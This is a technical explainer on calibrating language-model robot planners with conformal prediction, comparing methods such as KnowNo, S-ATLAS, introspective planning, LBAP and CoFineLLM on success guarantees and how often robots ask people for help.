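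The researchers then varied the error level to see how much help each method needed for a given success rate. KnowNo needed less help than Simple Set throughout, and the gap grew with ambiguity, reaching as much as 24% at some success rates. Both methods use the same scores from the same model, so the difference comes from how they build the set.

KnowNo's advantage over the other two serious rivals was less clear. Binary did well at some success levels. Ensemble Set reached high success with little help when the error level was loose, but it takes 20 times as much computation and its success rate has a ceiling. In some scenes the model never chose the right option in any of the 20 runs, so that option scored zero. Because the other options' scores already add up to 1, no target can bring the right one into the set. An ensemble with a conformal cut-off might beat both KnowNo and Ensemble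 Set, and Ren and colleagues suggest the combination for future work.

### Tests on real robots

The researchers tested KnowNo on two main physical set-ups. In the first, a robot arm sorted toy food, putting items a simulated person liked on a blue plate and items they disliked on a green one. Each trial put three of 28 items on the table. The prompt gave the person's opinion of only ten items, so the model had to guess the rest from the pattern, which was mostly a preference for healthy food. Because sorting takes several steps, KnowNo calibrated on whole sequences of steps so that its guarantee would cover the full task.

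In the second set-up, a mobile robot worked at an office kitchen counter with drawers, a microwave, a portable stove and three kinds of waste bin. The instructions were split equally among seven types. Some were clear ("Bring me a Coke"). Others could be satisfied in several ways, such as "Bring me something with a kick" when a Red Bull and a bag of jalapeño chips were in view. The remaining types left out a location, required working out what a pronoun referred to, or could be interpreted in an unsafe way, as with the bowl and the microwave.

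To compare ask rates fairly, Ren and colleagues tuned Simple Set's target in simulation until it planned as well as KnowNo. Simple Set's nominal target was 58% for sorting and 76% in the kitchen, compared with 75% and 85% for KnowNo. The team ran 50 trials of each method on the real arm for the sorting task.

| Task and method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Average set size | Steps with a question | Tasks with a question |
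|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 1.72 | 58% | 92% |
| Sorting, Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 2.04 | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting, No Help | 41% | 38% | – | 0% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 2.22 | 67% | 67% |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 2.38 | 81% | 81% |
| Kitchen, No Help | 62% | 51% | – | 0% | 0% |

KnowNo hit its planning target in both settings, and the share of steps at which it asked for help was 14 percentage points lower than Simple Set's. The sorting result of 76%, against a target of 75%, is imprecise because 38 successes in 50 trials are compatible with a true rate of about 63% to 86%. The difference between asking a question in 92% of tasks and in 100% is four trials.

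In the kitchen, KnowNo asked for help on 67 of every 100 instructions and raised the number of correct plans from 62 to 87. That is nearly three questions for each additional success. Some of the questions that did not add a success were still needed, because a robot that guesses between two drawers is right half the time.

The kitchen robot completed 76% of its tasks, short of the 85% the user had asked for. Its plans met that target, but the guarantee covers only the plans, and the robot's movements succeeded only about 86% of the time. In the sorting task the arm rarely failed, partly because the researchers had put clear tape on toys such as the donut so that the suction gripper could hold them.

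In one kitchen example in the paper's appendix, KnowNo chose the right action but should have asked first. The instruction was "Put the soda in the drawer", and there were a Coke, a Sprite and two drawers. KnowNo's set held only one action, putting the Coke in the top drawer, which happened to be what the person meant. Ren and colleagues attribute this choice to the model's bias towards top drawers. The trial counts as a success, but the same robot would put the soda in the wrong place for anyone who meant the middle drawer. The guarantee permits such errors as long as failures across all seven kinds of instruction stay within 15%.

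A smaller test, by contrast, used only ambiguous instructions. Two arms shared a table, and neither could reach the far side. A person might ask for a mango without saying which side they were standing on. With a target of 85%, the robot planned correctly 84% of the time and asked for help 92% of the time. In ten trials on the real arms, it succeeded nine times and asked nine times. Asking almost every time is the right behaviour here. Compared with the 18% ask rate for loosely described blocks, it is good evidence that KnowNo asks more often when instructions are more ambiguous.

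The ask rate also depends on the quality of the model. Ren and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on the kitchen tasks without running the robot, and KnowNo kept its success rate only by asking for help 86% of the time. GPT-3.5 favoured the letters D and E over A and B, and shuffling the options doesn't remove that bias because whichever action lands on D still gets the boost. KnowNo with GPT-3.5 asked more often than Simple Set did with PaLM-2L, so a better model reduced requests for help more than better calibration did.

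### Small sets and the number of questions

Allen Ren told Princeton Engineering that the team wanted "to minimize the overall amount of help that the robot needs". The paper defines minimal help as the smallest average number of options in the set, not as the fewest interruptions, and in KnowNo's results a smaller average set did not always mean fewer questions. With a version of PaLM-2L fine-tuned to follow instructions, the average set in the kitchen shrank from 2.22 options to 1.86, but the ask rate stayed at 67%. Sets of three or four options got smaller, but no more of them shrank to a single action. In the simulator, instructions with vague directions produced larger sets than those with vague numbers (2.23 against 2.17) but fewer questions (69% against 79%).

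The cut-off rule can be changed to count interruptions directly. Wang, Sun and Dobriban (2025), in *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction*, build a score from the objective

Pr(|*C*| > 1) + λ × (average size of *C*),

subject to the same coverage guarantee. When λ is very large, the method reduces to KnowNo's rule. When λ is zero, the set holds either the top option alone or every option there is. This makes sense if an interruption is the only cost, because once the robot has to ask, adding a third or fourth option costs nothing and improves coverage. It also makes for an unhelpful question, so the method uses a λ in between.

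On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, KnowNo's type of score left more than one answer in 67.5% of the sets, using the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 at 95% coverage. The new score, which changes one formula, cut this to 58.7%, so a planner that asks whenever more than one answer remains would ask less often. The average set grew only from 2.43 to 2.48 answers. These experiments did not use a robot, and the gain on kitchen instructions could be larger or smaller.

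Another remedy is to fine-tune the model to produce smaller sets, as Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) do in *CoFineLLM*. They argue that planners like KnowNo produce needlessly large sets, especially at high confidence levels, because the model isn't trained to produce small ones.

Long tasks limit how much either remedy can help the person. KnowNo asked at least one question in 92% of the sorting trials. If a trial takes three steps, one for each item, and the robot asks at 58% of steps, independently at each step, the chance of at least one question is 1 − 0.42³, or 93%, close to the measured rate. If the robot asked at 49% of steps instead, 87% of trials would still contain a question. To finish half of its trials without a question, it would have to ask at only about one step in five.

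## Guarantees over a whole task of many steps

Most household jobs take more than one decision. To heat soup, a robot has to choose a bowl, open the microwave, put the bowl in and set the time, and one wrong choice can spoil the job. Suppose the robot calibrates for single steps with ε = 0.05, so each prediction set contains the right action 95% of the time. If errors are independent across ten steps, all ten sets contain the right action only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

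Tasks can fail more often than they would if misses at different steps were independent. Li (2026) points out in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* that the failure rate over *K* steps can reach *K* times the rate for one step. With ten steps and a 5% miss rate at each, half of all tasks fail if no task contains more than one miss, but only 5% fail if the misses all occur in the same tasks. The same per-step guarantee is therefore compatible with any task success rate from 50% to 95%, and users are better off when misses cluster.

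The standard remedy is the union bound, which divides the allowed error among the steps. For 85% success over ten steps, each step gets an error level of 0.15/10, or 1.5%, and the guarantee holds however the misses are related. But such small error levels produce larger sets, and so more questions, and they need a lot of calibration data. With 400 calibration cases for each of the ten steps, even the strictest available cut-off, the worst score among the 400, has a 0.24% chance of missing the 1.5% error level at any one step. That adds up to as much as 2.4% over ten steps, more than the 1% that Ren and colleagues allow, so their robot would have to ask every time.

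### Why the steps of a task are not exchangeable

A developer who pools single steps from many runs into one calibration set has a second problem. Conformal prediction requires the new case to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, but steps in a run depend on each other. They share an instruction, so an unclear instruction can make several steps hard at once. The robot's own actions also determine what it sees next. If it puts the metal bowl in the microwave, it then faces a scene that never occurs in calibration runs where somebody chose the plastic one.

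Ren and colleagues solve this by treating the whole task as a single case, because tasks drawn independently from one source are exchangeable even though the steps inside them are not. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) likewise requires complete runs of tool-calling software agents to be exchangeable, while allowing actions within a run to depend on anything that came before. The robot system in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* also calibrates on sequences for this reason.

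### Calibrating on the least confident correct step

The developer collects *N* whole tasks and labels the right action at every step. A task's confidence is the lowest confidence that the planner assigned to any right action in it. If the right actions in a three-step task had confidences of 0.92, 0.52 and 0.85, the task's confidence is 0.52 and its score is 1 − 0.52 = 0.48. The rest of the calculation is the same as for single decisions, with tasks in place of steps. The robot then applies the resulting cut-off, 1 − q̂, at every step.

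Suppose nine calibration tasks have confidences of 0.81, 0.74, 0.69, 0.60, 0.52, 0.45, 0.38, 0.30 and 0.12, and each task's score is one minus its confidence. With ε = 0.2, q̂ is the eighth smallest score, 0.70, so the cut-off is a confidence of 0.30.

| Step | Confidence in the leading actions | Actions kept | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a bowl | Plastic 0.48, metal 0.44 | Two | Asks "which bowl?" |
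| Open the microwave | Open the door 0.93 | One | Opens it |
| Set the time | Two minutes 0.61, four minutes 0.31 | Two | Asks "how long?" |

The proof has to deal with the fact that the robot sees only one step at a time. Let *x*ᵗ be the scene at step *t* if every earlier action was right, and *f*(*x*ᵗ, *y*) the planner's confidence in action *y* there. The whole-task set contains every sequence of actions (*y*¹, …, *y*ᵀ) for which

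min over *t* of *f*(*x*ᵗ, *y*ᵗ) ≥ 1 − q̂.

By the ordinary conformal argument, this set contains the right sequence with probability at least 1 − ε. The robot can't write the set down at the start because it hasn't seen the later scenes, but it can build the set one step at a time. A sequence's score is the lowest of its step scores, so the sequence is in the whole-task set if and only if *f*(*x*ᵗ, *y*ᵗ) ≥ 1 − q̂ at every step *t*, which means that *y*ᵗ is in the set the robot builds at that step. The whole-task set is therefore the product of the sets built at each step.

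An average would not have this property, because a doubtful first action could qualify if later actions were confident enough, and the robot can't know about those when it takes the first step.

If the planner's confidences are true probabilities, the probability of a whole sequence is their product, and the minimum can rank sequences differently. For example, two steps at 0.90 have a larger minimum than steps at 0.85 and 1.00 but a smaller product (0.81 against 0.85). Ren and colleagues carry over the theorem that accurate confidences give the smallest average sets, but accurate step confidences don't make the minimum an accurate probability for the sequence. That part of their result is therefore weaker than it looks, though the coverage guarantee is unaffected.

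*PASC* (Kotte, 2026) applies the same idea to any chain of software stages, using the worst score in the chain as the score for the whole. In a three-stage system for identifying names in news text, with a target of 90%, calibrating each stage separately covered all three 86.5% of the time, the union bound 93.4% and the worst-score method 96.4%. These figures only weakly support the method, because with distinct scores it should cover almost exactly 90%, and when Kotte lowered the target to 80%, it covered only 76.6%.

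### How correct answers keep the robot on the calibrated path

The calibration tasks contain only scenes that follow from right actions, so the guarantee would mean little if the robot reached other scenes. The person's answers prevent this. The first scene doesn't depend on anything the robot has done, and if the robot's set contains the right action there, the robot takes it, with or without the person's help. The second scene is then the one that calibration assumed, and the same reasoning applies from then on.

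The other possibility is that some prediction set omits the right action. The task then counts as failed, so it doesn't matter that later scenes are unfamiliar. Whether a set omits the right action depends only on the planner's confidences along the correct path, which the robot's mistakes can't alter. The probability of such an omission during the task is at most ε.

The argument needs more care when a task can be completed correctly in several ways. For example, a robot asked to pick up three blocks can take them in any order. At each step, the calibration software follows the acceptable action with the highest confidence, which reduces the tree of valid plans to one branch. When the robot asks for help, the person has to follow that branch too, so the robot ranks its options by confidence and asks the person to choose the highest-ranked acceptable one. If the person chooses a lower-ranked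 block because they prefer it, the robot may still pick up all three, but the proof no longer covers the task.

A robot that never asks for help loses this link between coverage and success. In *CPNav*, Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026) calibrated a robot that searches unfamiliar buildings for an object such as a chair or a bed. They set a cut-off for its actions using 500 simulated searches, each scored by the lowest-scoring action on a successful route. In use, the robot takes the highest-scoring action that passes the cut-off, and if none passes, it turns round and tries a branch it skipped earlier. The theorem guarantees that a good route survives the filter at the promised rate, but not that the robot will take it, because no person is there to pick it out. Still, compared with acting on raw scores, the method raised the success rate by a relative 6.2% and 12.4% on two simulated sets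 of buildings, and by 24.9% in a real-world test of only 24 searches.

### What longer tasks cost

Whole tasks take longer to label than single decisions. Ren and colleagues needed about four hours to label 400 multi-step examples, more than twice as long as for 400 single decisions.

The mix of task lengths must also stay the same. Suppose nine tasks in ten have three steps, the rest have ten, and the right action passes the cut-off at 95% of steps, independently. About 86% of the short tasks and 60% of the long ones succeed, for an average of 83%, which overstates success on the long tasks. If the user starts asking for only ten-step tasks, success drops to 60% even though the robot has not changed.

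Longer tasks also lower the cut-off, because more steps mean more chances that the planner was very unsure at one of them. For 85% success with independent steps, the cut-off must be low enough that correct actions fall below it at the following rates.

| Steps in the task | Allowed miss rate per step | Union bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 3 | 5.3% | 5% |
| 10 | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| 50 | 0.32% | 0.3% |

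When misses are independent, sequence-level calibration needs less data than the union bound but otherwise gains almost nothing over it. Its main advantage comes when hard steps cluster in the same tasks, because it counts such a task as one failure instead of several. However, a hard step in the calibration tasks lowers the cut-off for every step, so the robot also asks for help more often at easy ones.

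Developers have mostly dealt with the difficulty of guaranteeing a whole task by accepting more failures. KnowNo's success target was ten percentage points lower for multi-step sorting than for single kitchen decisions. Chen and colleagues set the accepted risk at 0.3 in simulation, where their robot could take up to 200 steps, and at 0.45 on hardware, where it could take up to 100. On hardware, then, the theorem guarantees only that a good route remains available 55% of the time. They also reduce the difficulty by continuing to explore during calibration after the robot first reaches the goal, looking for a successful route whose lowest-scoring action has a higher score.

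### Several robots at once

A team needs a decision for every robot at each time step. One option is to treat the team as a single robot with many arms and score joint actions, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of robots. With 28 possible actions per robot, two robots have 784 joint actions and 15 robots have about 5 × 10²¹.

*Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) avoids this with a planner called S-ATLAS, in which the robots choose in turn. Each robot has its own language model, which reads the mission, the team's decisions so far and the choices earlier robots made for the current time step. It then scores the 28 actions for that robot alone. A mission of *H* time steps with *N* robots becomes a sequence of *H* × *N* decisions, and calibration works as before, scoring each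 mission by its least confident correct decision. The small sets for individual robots also show which robot is unsure, unlike a set of joint actions.

An unsure robot first draws up a new order in which the robots choose actions, and the whole team decides that time step again. If a robot's set of possible actions still contains more than one after a fixed number of attempts, the robot shows the set to a human operator, who picks an action or halts the mission. In one example, a water bottle was inside a closed fridge. The first robot's set contained both going to the bottle and going to the fridge. When the second robot chose first instead, its set contained only going to the fridge. Reordering resolved two of the five uncertain scenarios that Wang and colleagues tried.

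That result is a little worrying because a new order changes little in the prompt beyond the robot's number. Some of the uncertainty therefore came from noise in the scores rather than from the mission.

Reordering may also weaken the guarantee. Wang and colleagues argue that it doesn't, because the calibration missions can include different orders. That argument covers an order picked at random, but a team that keeps reordering until every set holds one action is picking the order by its result. A mission with one time step and one retry can fail because the first order yields a single wrong action, or because the first order leaves more than one action in the set and the second yields a single wrong action. In the worst case, those chances add up to 2ε. The main experiments didn't test this because they allowed no retries.

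Those experiments used 110 simulated household missions, with teams of up to 15 robots and 30 calibration missions for each test. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the plans were correct in 94.6% of missions at a 90% target and 96.6% at a 95% target. The second figure is close to the 96.8% (30/31) that theory predicts when the 95% target uses the worst of the 30 calibration scores. The robots asked a human for help with 4.4% of their decisions at the 90% target and 8.1% at the 95% target. With the weaker Llama 2-7b, an open model from Meta, those rates rose to 25% and 40%.

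Even at 4.4%, about three missions in four would include a question if each had 30 decisions and the questions were independent.

Wang and colleagues also compared S-ATLAS with the joint planner on 20 missions for teams of two robots, the only team size at which the joint planner was practical.

| Model and target | S-ATLAS, help rate | Joint planner, help rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7b, 80% | 16% | 62% |
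| Llama 2-7b, 90% | 29% | 88% |
| Llama 3-8b, 80% | 1.4% | 13.4% |
| Llama 3-8b, 90% | 8% | 30% |

If the joint planner's rate counts joint decisions, the gap is somewhat smaller than it looks, because each joint decision covers two robots. A 16% rate per robot would mean a question at about 29% of time steps, still less than half the joint planner's 62%. S-ATLAS also planned in 3 or 4 minutes, while the joint planner took 23 or 24.

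Wang and colleagues tried the shortcut of having the language model propose four joint actions, as KnowNo does for one robot. The four included a valid action at 95% of steps for a single robot, but at only 48% for three robots and 20% for ten.

All these figures apply to plans. S-ATLAS finishes the whole plan before the robots move, and it assumes that they carry out every action without error in a known, unchanging environment.

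### Calibrated steps and uncalibrated tasks

An agent could also handle a long task by estimating its chance of finishing and asking for help when that chance gets too low. The obvious estimate is the product of its confidences at each step. Lin and colleagues use a coin toss to show why this estimate can fail even if the confidence at every step is perfectly calibrated.

Suppose an agent takes two steps, and both succeed if a fair coin lands heads. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 0.5 at each is calibrated. The product is 0.25, but the agent completes the task half the time. Now suppose the first step succeeds on heads and the second on tails. Confidences of 0.5 are still calibrated and the product is still 0.25, but the agent never completes the task. For two steps with success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and correlation ρ,

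Pr(both succeed) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

and nothing in the individual confidences reveals ρ.

The probability that a whole task succeeds is the product of the steps' success probabilities, if each is conditional on all earlier steps having succeeded. Li proves that an agent can likewise multiply the coverage rates of its conformal sets if each rate holds among the tasks that have gone right so far. Ordinary calibration of single steps doesn't guarantee this.

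The argument assumes that a failed step makes the whole task fail, which is not true of an agent that can retry. The multiplication works by definition if a step counts as successful whenever the task can still be completed afterwards, but an agent in the middle of a task can't observe whether that is the case, and estimating it was the original problem.

To measure how well agents estimate it, Lin and colleagues had them report, at every step, the probability that they would eventually succeed. They group these reports into ten bins and compute

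TC-ECE = sum over bins of (share of reports in the bin) × |success rate − average reported probability|.

The name stands for trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error, and zero is perfect. They also give AUROC, the probability that a report from a successful run is higher than one from a failed run, where 0.5 is no better than random guessing. The baseline is a simple statistical model that uses only the step number.

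One test used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several articles, and allowed at most six steps. The other used ALFWorld, a simulated household, and allowed at most 50.

| Task and model | Success rate | Stated probability: TC-ECE, AUROC | Step number only: TC-ECE, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 66% | 0.125, 0.59 | 0.046, 0.56 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 51% | 0.209, 0.53 | 0.021, 0.76 |
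| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 0.650, 0.29 | 0.009, 0.77 |

In ALFWorld, the step number did better than both models' stated probabilities on every measure, because successful runs end early and failing ones continue to the step limit. Llama's stated probabilities were misleading, since they tended to be higher in runs that failed.

On HotpotQA, the differences were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Lin and colleagues repeated that test with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its stated probabilities separated successes from failures better than the step number did, but they were much further from the true rates. All the 50-step evidence comes from small open models, so stronger ones may do better on long tasks. The baseline also had an advantage because it was fitted to data from the same task. When Lin and colleagues applied a similar correction to the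 stated probabilities in ALFWorld, the probabilities became as well calibrated as the baseline but still ranked runs worse.

In all four tests, the stated probabilities shifted toward overconfidence as the runs went on. In ALFWorld, the Qwen model's stated probabilities were 12 percentage points too low over the first ten steps and 42 points too high over the last ten. These errors partly cancel in an overall average, so Lin and colleagues recommend reporting calibration separately for each stage of a run.

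The ALFWorld runs also confirm that mistakes cluster in the same runs. Lin and colleagues counted a step as correct if it didn't lengthen the built-in expert's remaining plan. By step 20, 62% of the Qwen model's runs had no mistakes, compared with the 49% expected from multiplying its success rates at each step as if mistakes were independent. By step 50, 27% had no mistakes, compared with an expected 14%. Sequence-level calibration improves on the union bound when mistakes cluster in this way.

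Multiplying stated confidences compounds any overconfidence in them. In chains of four maths problems, overconfidence made the product about 0.47 too high, and the clustering of errors offset only about 0.05 of that.

The first mistake in ALFWorld typically came about a third of the way through a run for the Qwen model and a fifth of the way for Llama. At that step, average stated confidence in the action was 0.86 for Qwen and 0.84 for Llama, so a trigger set to request help below 0.8 would usually not have done so. In about 60% of these runs, the agent later got back to a position as good as the one before the mistake. Only 10% of the Qwen runs and 8% of the Llama runs went on to succeed, because recovering had used up too many of the 50 steps.

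## Where the confidence scores come from and how they set the number of questions

The coverage guarantee holds for any confidence score, so a better score mainly lets an agent reach the same success rate with fewer questions. KnowNo takes its scores from the probabilities that a language model gives to five answer letters. Scores can also come from other methods, some of which work with models that return only text.

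### Four kinds of score

| Score | What the software computes | Extra cost per decision | Access needed | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token probability | The model's probability for each option's letter | One short model call | Token probabilities | Favours some letters, and splits probability between equally good options |
| Stated confidence | A number or phrase the model writes for each option | Almost none | Text only | Too high, and mostly round numbers |
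| Agreement | The share of repeated answers that pick each option | One call per repeat | Text only | High when the model repeats one mistake, zero for options it never picks |
| Feasibility | Whether each action is possible and safe in the scene | From nothing to one call per option | A list of objects, camera images or token probabilities | Can't separate two feasible actions |

Letter probabilities add up to 1, so two equally good actions can score at most 0.5 each. A variant avoids this by showing the model one proposed action at a time and using the probability it gives to the word "True" as the score. Two good actions can then both score 0.9, but the model must be called once per action.

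A model can state its confidence in one extra line of text. Lin and colleagues cite studies in which models gave high, rounded numbers and hedged less than people do. The number also depends on how the prompt asks for it, and it can shift towards what the user seems to want to hear. A robot whose user sounds sure of the instruction may therefore report more confidence than it should.

To measure agreement, the software asks the same question many times and counts the answers. It must first group free-text answers by meaning. Lin and colleagues point out that this is hard for actions, because two differently written database queries can return the same result, while two identical calls to an online service can return different results if something changed in between. Lettered options remove most of this difficulty.

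Feasibility estimates go back to SayCan, which trained a value function to predict whether each skill would succeed. Training one for every action in a home would take far more data than anyone has. Mullen and Manocha (2024), in *LAP, Using Action Feasibility for Improved Uncertainty Alignment*, tested three substitutes that need no training. The one that takes the least computation scores an action 1 if every object it mentions is on the robot's list of objects in the scene and 0 otherwise. Another averages an image model's confidence that each object is there. The third asks a language model whether the action is "possible and safe" and uses the probability it assigns to "True" as the score.

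Developers can also estimate uncertainty from a model's internal activations, though most commercial models don't expose them. *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robots Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) trains small networks on these activations to estimate separately how clear a task is, how familiar it is to the model, and how much uncertainty is inherent in it.

### When the provider hides token probabilities

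Agreement among repeated answers is the most direct replacement for letter probabilities. The software sends the model the lettered question 20 times, shuffling the options each time, and uses the share of answers that pick each action as its confidence in that action. The repeated shuffling also spreads the model's bias towards certain letters roughly evenly across the actions.

Vote shares cause two problems for the conformal step. With 20 votes a score can take only 21 values, so ties are common and the scores need a little random noise to break them. The worse problem is that the right action sometimes gets no votes, which gives it a conformal score of 1, the highest possible. If this happens in more than about a fraction ε of the calibration cases, q̂ is also 1 and the cut-off falls to zero. Every option then stays in the set, and the agent always asks.

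Adding a second signal can fix this. For example, the developer could average the vote share with the model's stated confidence, so that an action with no votes but a stated confidence of 0.3 still ranks above an absurd one. The guarantee holds for any such formula, as long as the developer settles on it before calibration.

Another way around the restriction is to have the closed model write the options and an open model, which exposes its probabilities, choose among them. A small experiment by Mullen and Manocha suggests that the scoring model can be weaker than the planner. When they used GPT-3.5-Turbo only to judge feasibility and kept a stronger model for everything else, the help rate rose by less than 4% on average.

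The number of scoring calls depends mostly on the length of the task. A ten-step task needs 10 calls if the scores come from letter probabilities and 200 if they come from 20 votes per step. Twenty calls per step may be acceptable for a robot that takes a minute to open a drawer, but less so for a software agent that makes a decision every second.

### How a sharper score removes questions

Suppose a developer has nine labelled kitchen instructions, accepts an error level of ε = 0.2, and scores the instructions in two ways. Under either method, the cut-off is the second-lowest confidence score given to a correct action.

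| Score | Confidence in the right action, nine cases | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.88, 0.79, 0.71, 0.64, 0.55, 0.47, 0.41, 0.28, 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Sharper | 0.96, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81, 0.74, 0.68, 0.45, 0.22 | 0.45 |

Coverage is 80% with either score. The robot then receives four new instructions.

| Instruction and scene | Old score, two leading actions | Sharper score, two leading actions |
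|---|---|---|
| "Bring me the Coke", with a Coke and a Pepsi | 0.63, 0.30: asks | 0.93, 0.04: acts |
| "Put the bowl in the microwave", with a plastic and a metal bowl | 0.44, 0.41: asks | 0.88, 0.07: acts |
| "Throw the old sponge away", with a dirty and a clean sponge | 0.52, 0.40: asks | 0.63, 0.32: acts |
| "Put the Coke in the drawer", with two drawers | 0.46, 0.43: asks | 0.48, 0.47: asks |

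The number of questions falls from four to one, and the remaining question is the one a person would want to be asked. In the first two rows, the wrong action's confidence drops sharply. In the sponge example, the higher cut-off makes the difference, since a rival option with a confidence of 0.32 would have passed the old cut-off of 0.28 but fails the new one.

The higher cut-off also risks letting the robot act when the model is unsure. If the model had scored the two drawers 0.52 and 0.42, the robot would have put the Coke in the first drawer without asking, on little better than even odds. Once the cut-off passes 0.5, at most one action can be in the set because the scores add up to 1, so the robot asks only when the set is empty.

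### Introspective planning: retrieved examples of reasoning

*Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) refines the score by showing the model how to reason about similar instructions. For each task in a knowledge base, a language model lists candidate actions, a person supplies the valid ones, and the model explains why they are valid. When a new instruction arrives, the software adds the three stored instructions closest in meaning, with their explanations, to the prompt. The model reasons about the new scene before it picks a letter, and the letter probabilities go through the usual conformal step.

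The knowledge base held 400 tasks, though about 100 were enough for satisfactory results. These tasks must differ from the calibration cases. Otherwise the prompt would contain each calibration case's own answer, and the model would score far better on those cases than in the user's kitchen.

Liang and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4 Turbo on 200 kitchen instructions that emphasized safety. The conformal methods had a target success rate of 85%. The paper's "exact-set rate" is how often the prediction set exactly matches the set of valid actions. The over-ask rate covers only unambiguous tasks.

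| Method | Success | Ask rate | Exact-set rate | Over-ask rate | Wrong when acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5% | 77.5% | 37.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% |
| Introspective planning with conformal prediction | 87.5% | 63.0% | 58.0% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Model writes the set itself, ordinary prompt | 82.5% | 63.0% | 73.5% | 3.8% | 36.2% |
| Model writes the set itself, introspective planning | 96.5% | 67.5% | 93.0% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

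KnowNo asked for help on about half of the instructions that needed no question, and the retrieved examples nearly eliminated these unnecessary requests. They had less effect on accidents. KnowNo was wrong in 35.3% of the cases where it acted alone, but it seldom acted alone. Multiplying each conformal planner's error rate when acting alone by how often it did so gives a wrong unassisted action in roughly 8% of all trials for both. The sharper score led to more correct independent actions and about the same number of wrong ones, as expected when the error level is fixed.

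In the last row, the model wrote down the set of valid actions itself after reading the retrieved examples, and it beat the conformal version on every measure except the ask rate. It asked slightly more often, and only when the task was ambiguous. Liang and colleagues call this a trade-off, because the direct method carries no guarantee. A developer can get much of the same assurance by testing the planner on labelled cases. With 193 successes in 200, the true success rate is above about 92% with 99% confidence, provided that new instructions come from the same source. But the direct method doesn't let the user choose the success rate, and a weaker model might do much worse, as PaLM-2L did when Ren and colleagues asked it to write its own sets.

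Part of the gap comes from the letter format. When three bowls are all suitable, the model has to divide its probability among them, so correct actions score low in calibration, the cut-off falls and irrelevant options enter the set. Liang and colleagues say that a method allowing several correct answers would suit ambiguous tasks better, but their first attempt produced even larger sets. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* pursues that idea with a score based on the user's intent.

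The human labels also matter. A rival method retrieved explanations that the model had written without seeing the right answers, and these were often misleading. With that method, the model wrote its own sets and was wrong in 26.1% of the cases where it acted alone, compared with 3.8% with labelled examples.

### LBAP: combining confidence with feasibility

Mullen and Manocha leave the prompt mostly as KnowNo had it and change the arithmetic. For each action they compute

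score = (letter probability) × (feasibility).

In KnowNo's microwave example, the plastic bowl has a letter probability of 0.44 and the metal bowl 0.41. Suppose the feasibility check gives 0.95 to the plastic bowl, 0.05 to the metal one and 0.9 to the other options. The products are 0.42 for plastic and 0.02 for metal, so plastic goes from nearly tied to clearly ahead. All products are smaller than the original probabilities, so the cut-off can't rise as it did in the invented example. The robot asks less because the scores of wrong actions fall more than those of right ones.

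Dividing each product by the sum of all five would raise the plastic bowl's score to 0.73. This is Bayes' rule, with the letter probability as the prior belief about what the person wants and feasibility as the evidence. The first version, LAP, leaves out the division. The revised version, *LBAP* (Mullen and Manocha, 2024), presents the method as Bayesian inference that accounts for both the objects in the scene and general knowledge of the world.

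LAP was tested on KnowNo's tasks with GPT-4. In the simulated tabletop task, the simple check against the object list cut the help rate from 30.1% to 8.9% at 60% success. In a real kitchen, the list check multiplied by the "possible and safe" question worked best, cutting the help rate from 63% to 42% at 70% success. The robot had no arm, so it drove to the right object and a person put the object in its basket.

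These figures come from varying the cut-off widely and comparing the methods at equal success rates. They show that the product is a better score than the letter probability alone, but the comparison didn't test a guarantee. A developer could calibrate the product like any other score. The success rates are also lower than most users would want, and the figures don't show how large the gain is at 95%.

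Checking feasibility removes mistakes about the world, such as fetching a coffee cup that the model invented because the user mentioned one. It can't help the robot choose between two drawers that both open. If the robot's camera misses the plastic bowl, the list check gives the right action a score of zero, and no cut-off above zero will include it. Most of the experiments gave the robot a perfect list of objects. In 20 trials with a list from an image model, that model invented objects in four scenes, and the image-based feasibility score helped screen them out.

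### CoFineLLM: training the model to leave one action

CoFineLLM, which Wang and colleagues released in November 2025, changes the language model itself. Ordinary fine-tuning rewards the model for giving the right action a high probability. CoFineLLM adds a penalty whenever the prediction set would contain the right action along with others:

loss = (ordinary loss) + λ × (penalty for extra actions).

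The penalty for one decision is the amount by which the highest score among the wrong actions exceeds the cut-off. For example, with a cut-off of 0.30 and a right action scoring 0.55, the penalty is 0.10 if the highest wrong score is 0.40 and zero if it is 0.25. The penalty is also zero when the right action scores below the cut-off, because the model then needs to learn the right action before it learns to exclude others. The model's scores change during training, so the software recalculates the cut-off from a calibration set at regular intervals.

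Wang and colleagues also tried an older loss, designed for image classifiers, that leaves out the ordinary loss and penalizes large sets even when the right action is missing. The model learned nothing with it. Because the untrained model was confidently wrong, small changes to its parameters hardly affected the older loss, so training could not determine which changes would help. They credit the ordinary loss in their formula with avoiding this problem.

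The test used Gemma3-1B, a small open model from Google, in a simulated grid world where a robot turns, moves, and picks up or drops objects. Fine-tuning used 4,000 missions. Without fine-tuning, the model kept all six possible actions as candidates at every step, so it asked for help every time.

| Target success | Steps with a question, ordinary fine-tuning | Steps with a question, CoFineLLM | Missions with no question, ordinary fine-tuning | Missions with no question, CoFineLLM |
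|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 76.3% | 92.2% |
| 90% | 7.2% | 4.4% | 60.0% | 70.3% |
| 95% | 12.7% | 9.7% | 41.2% | 49.8% |
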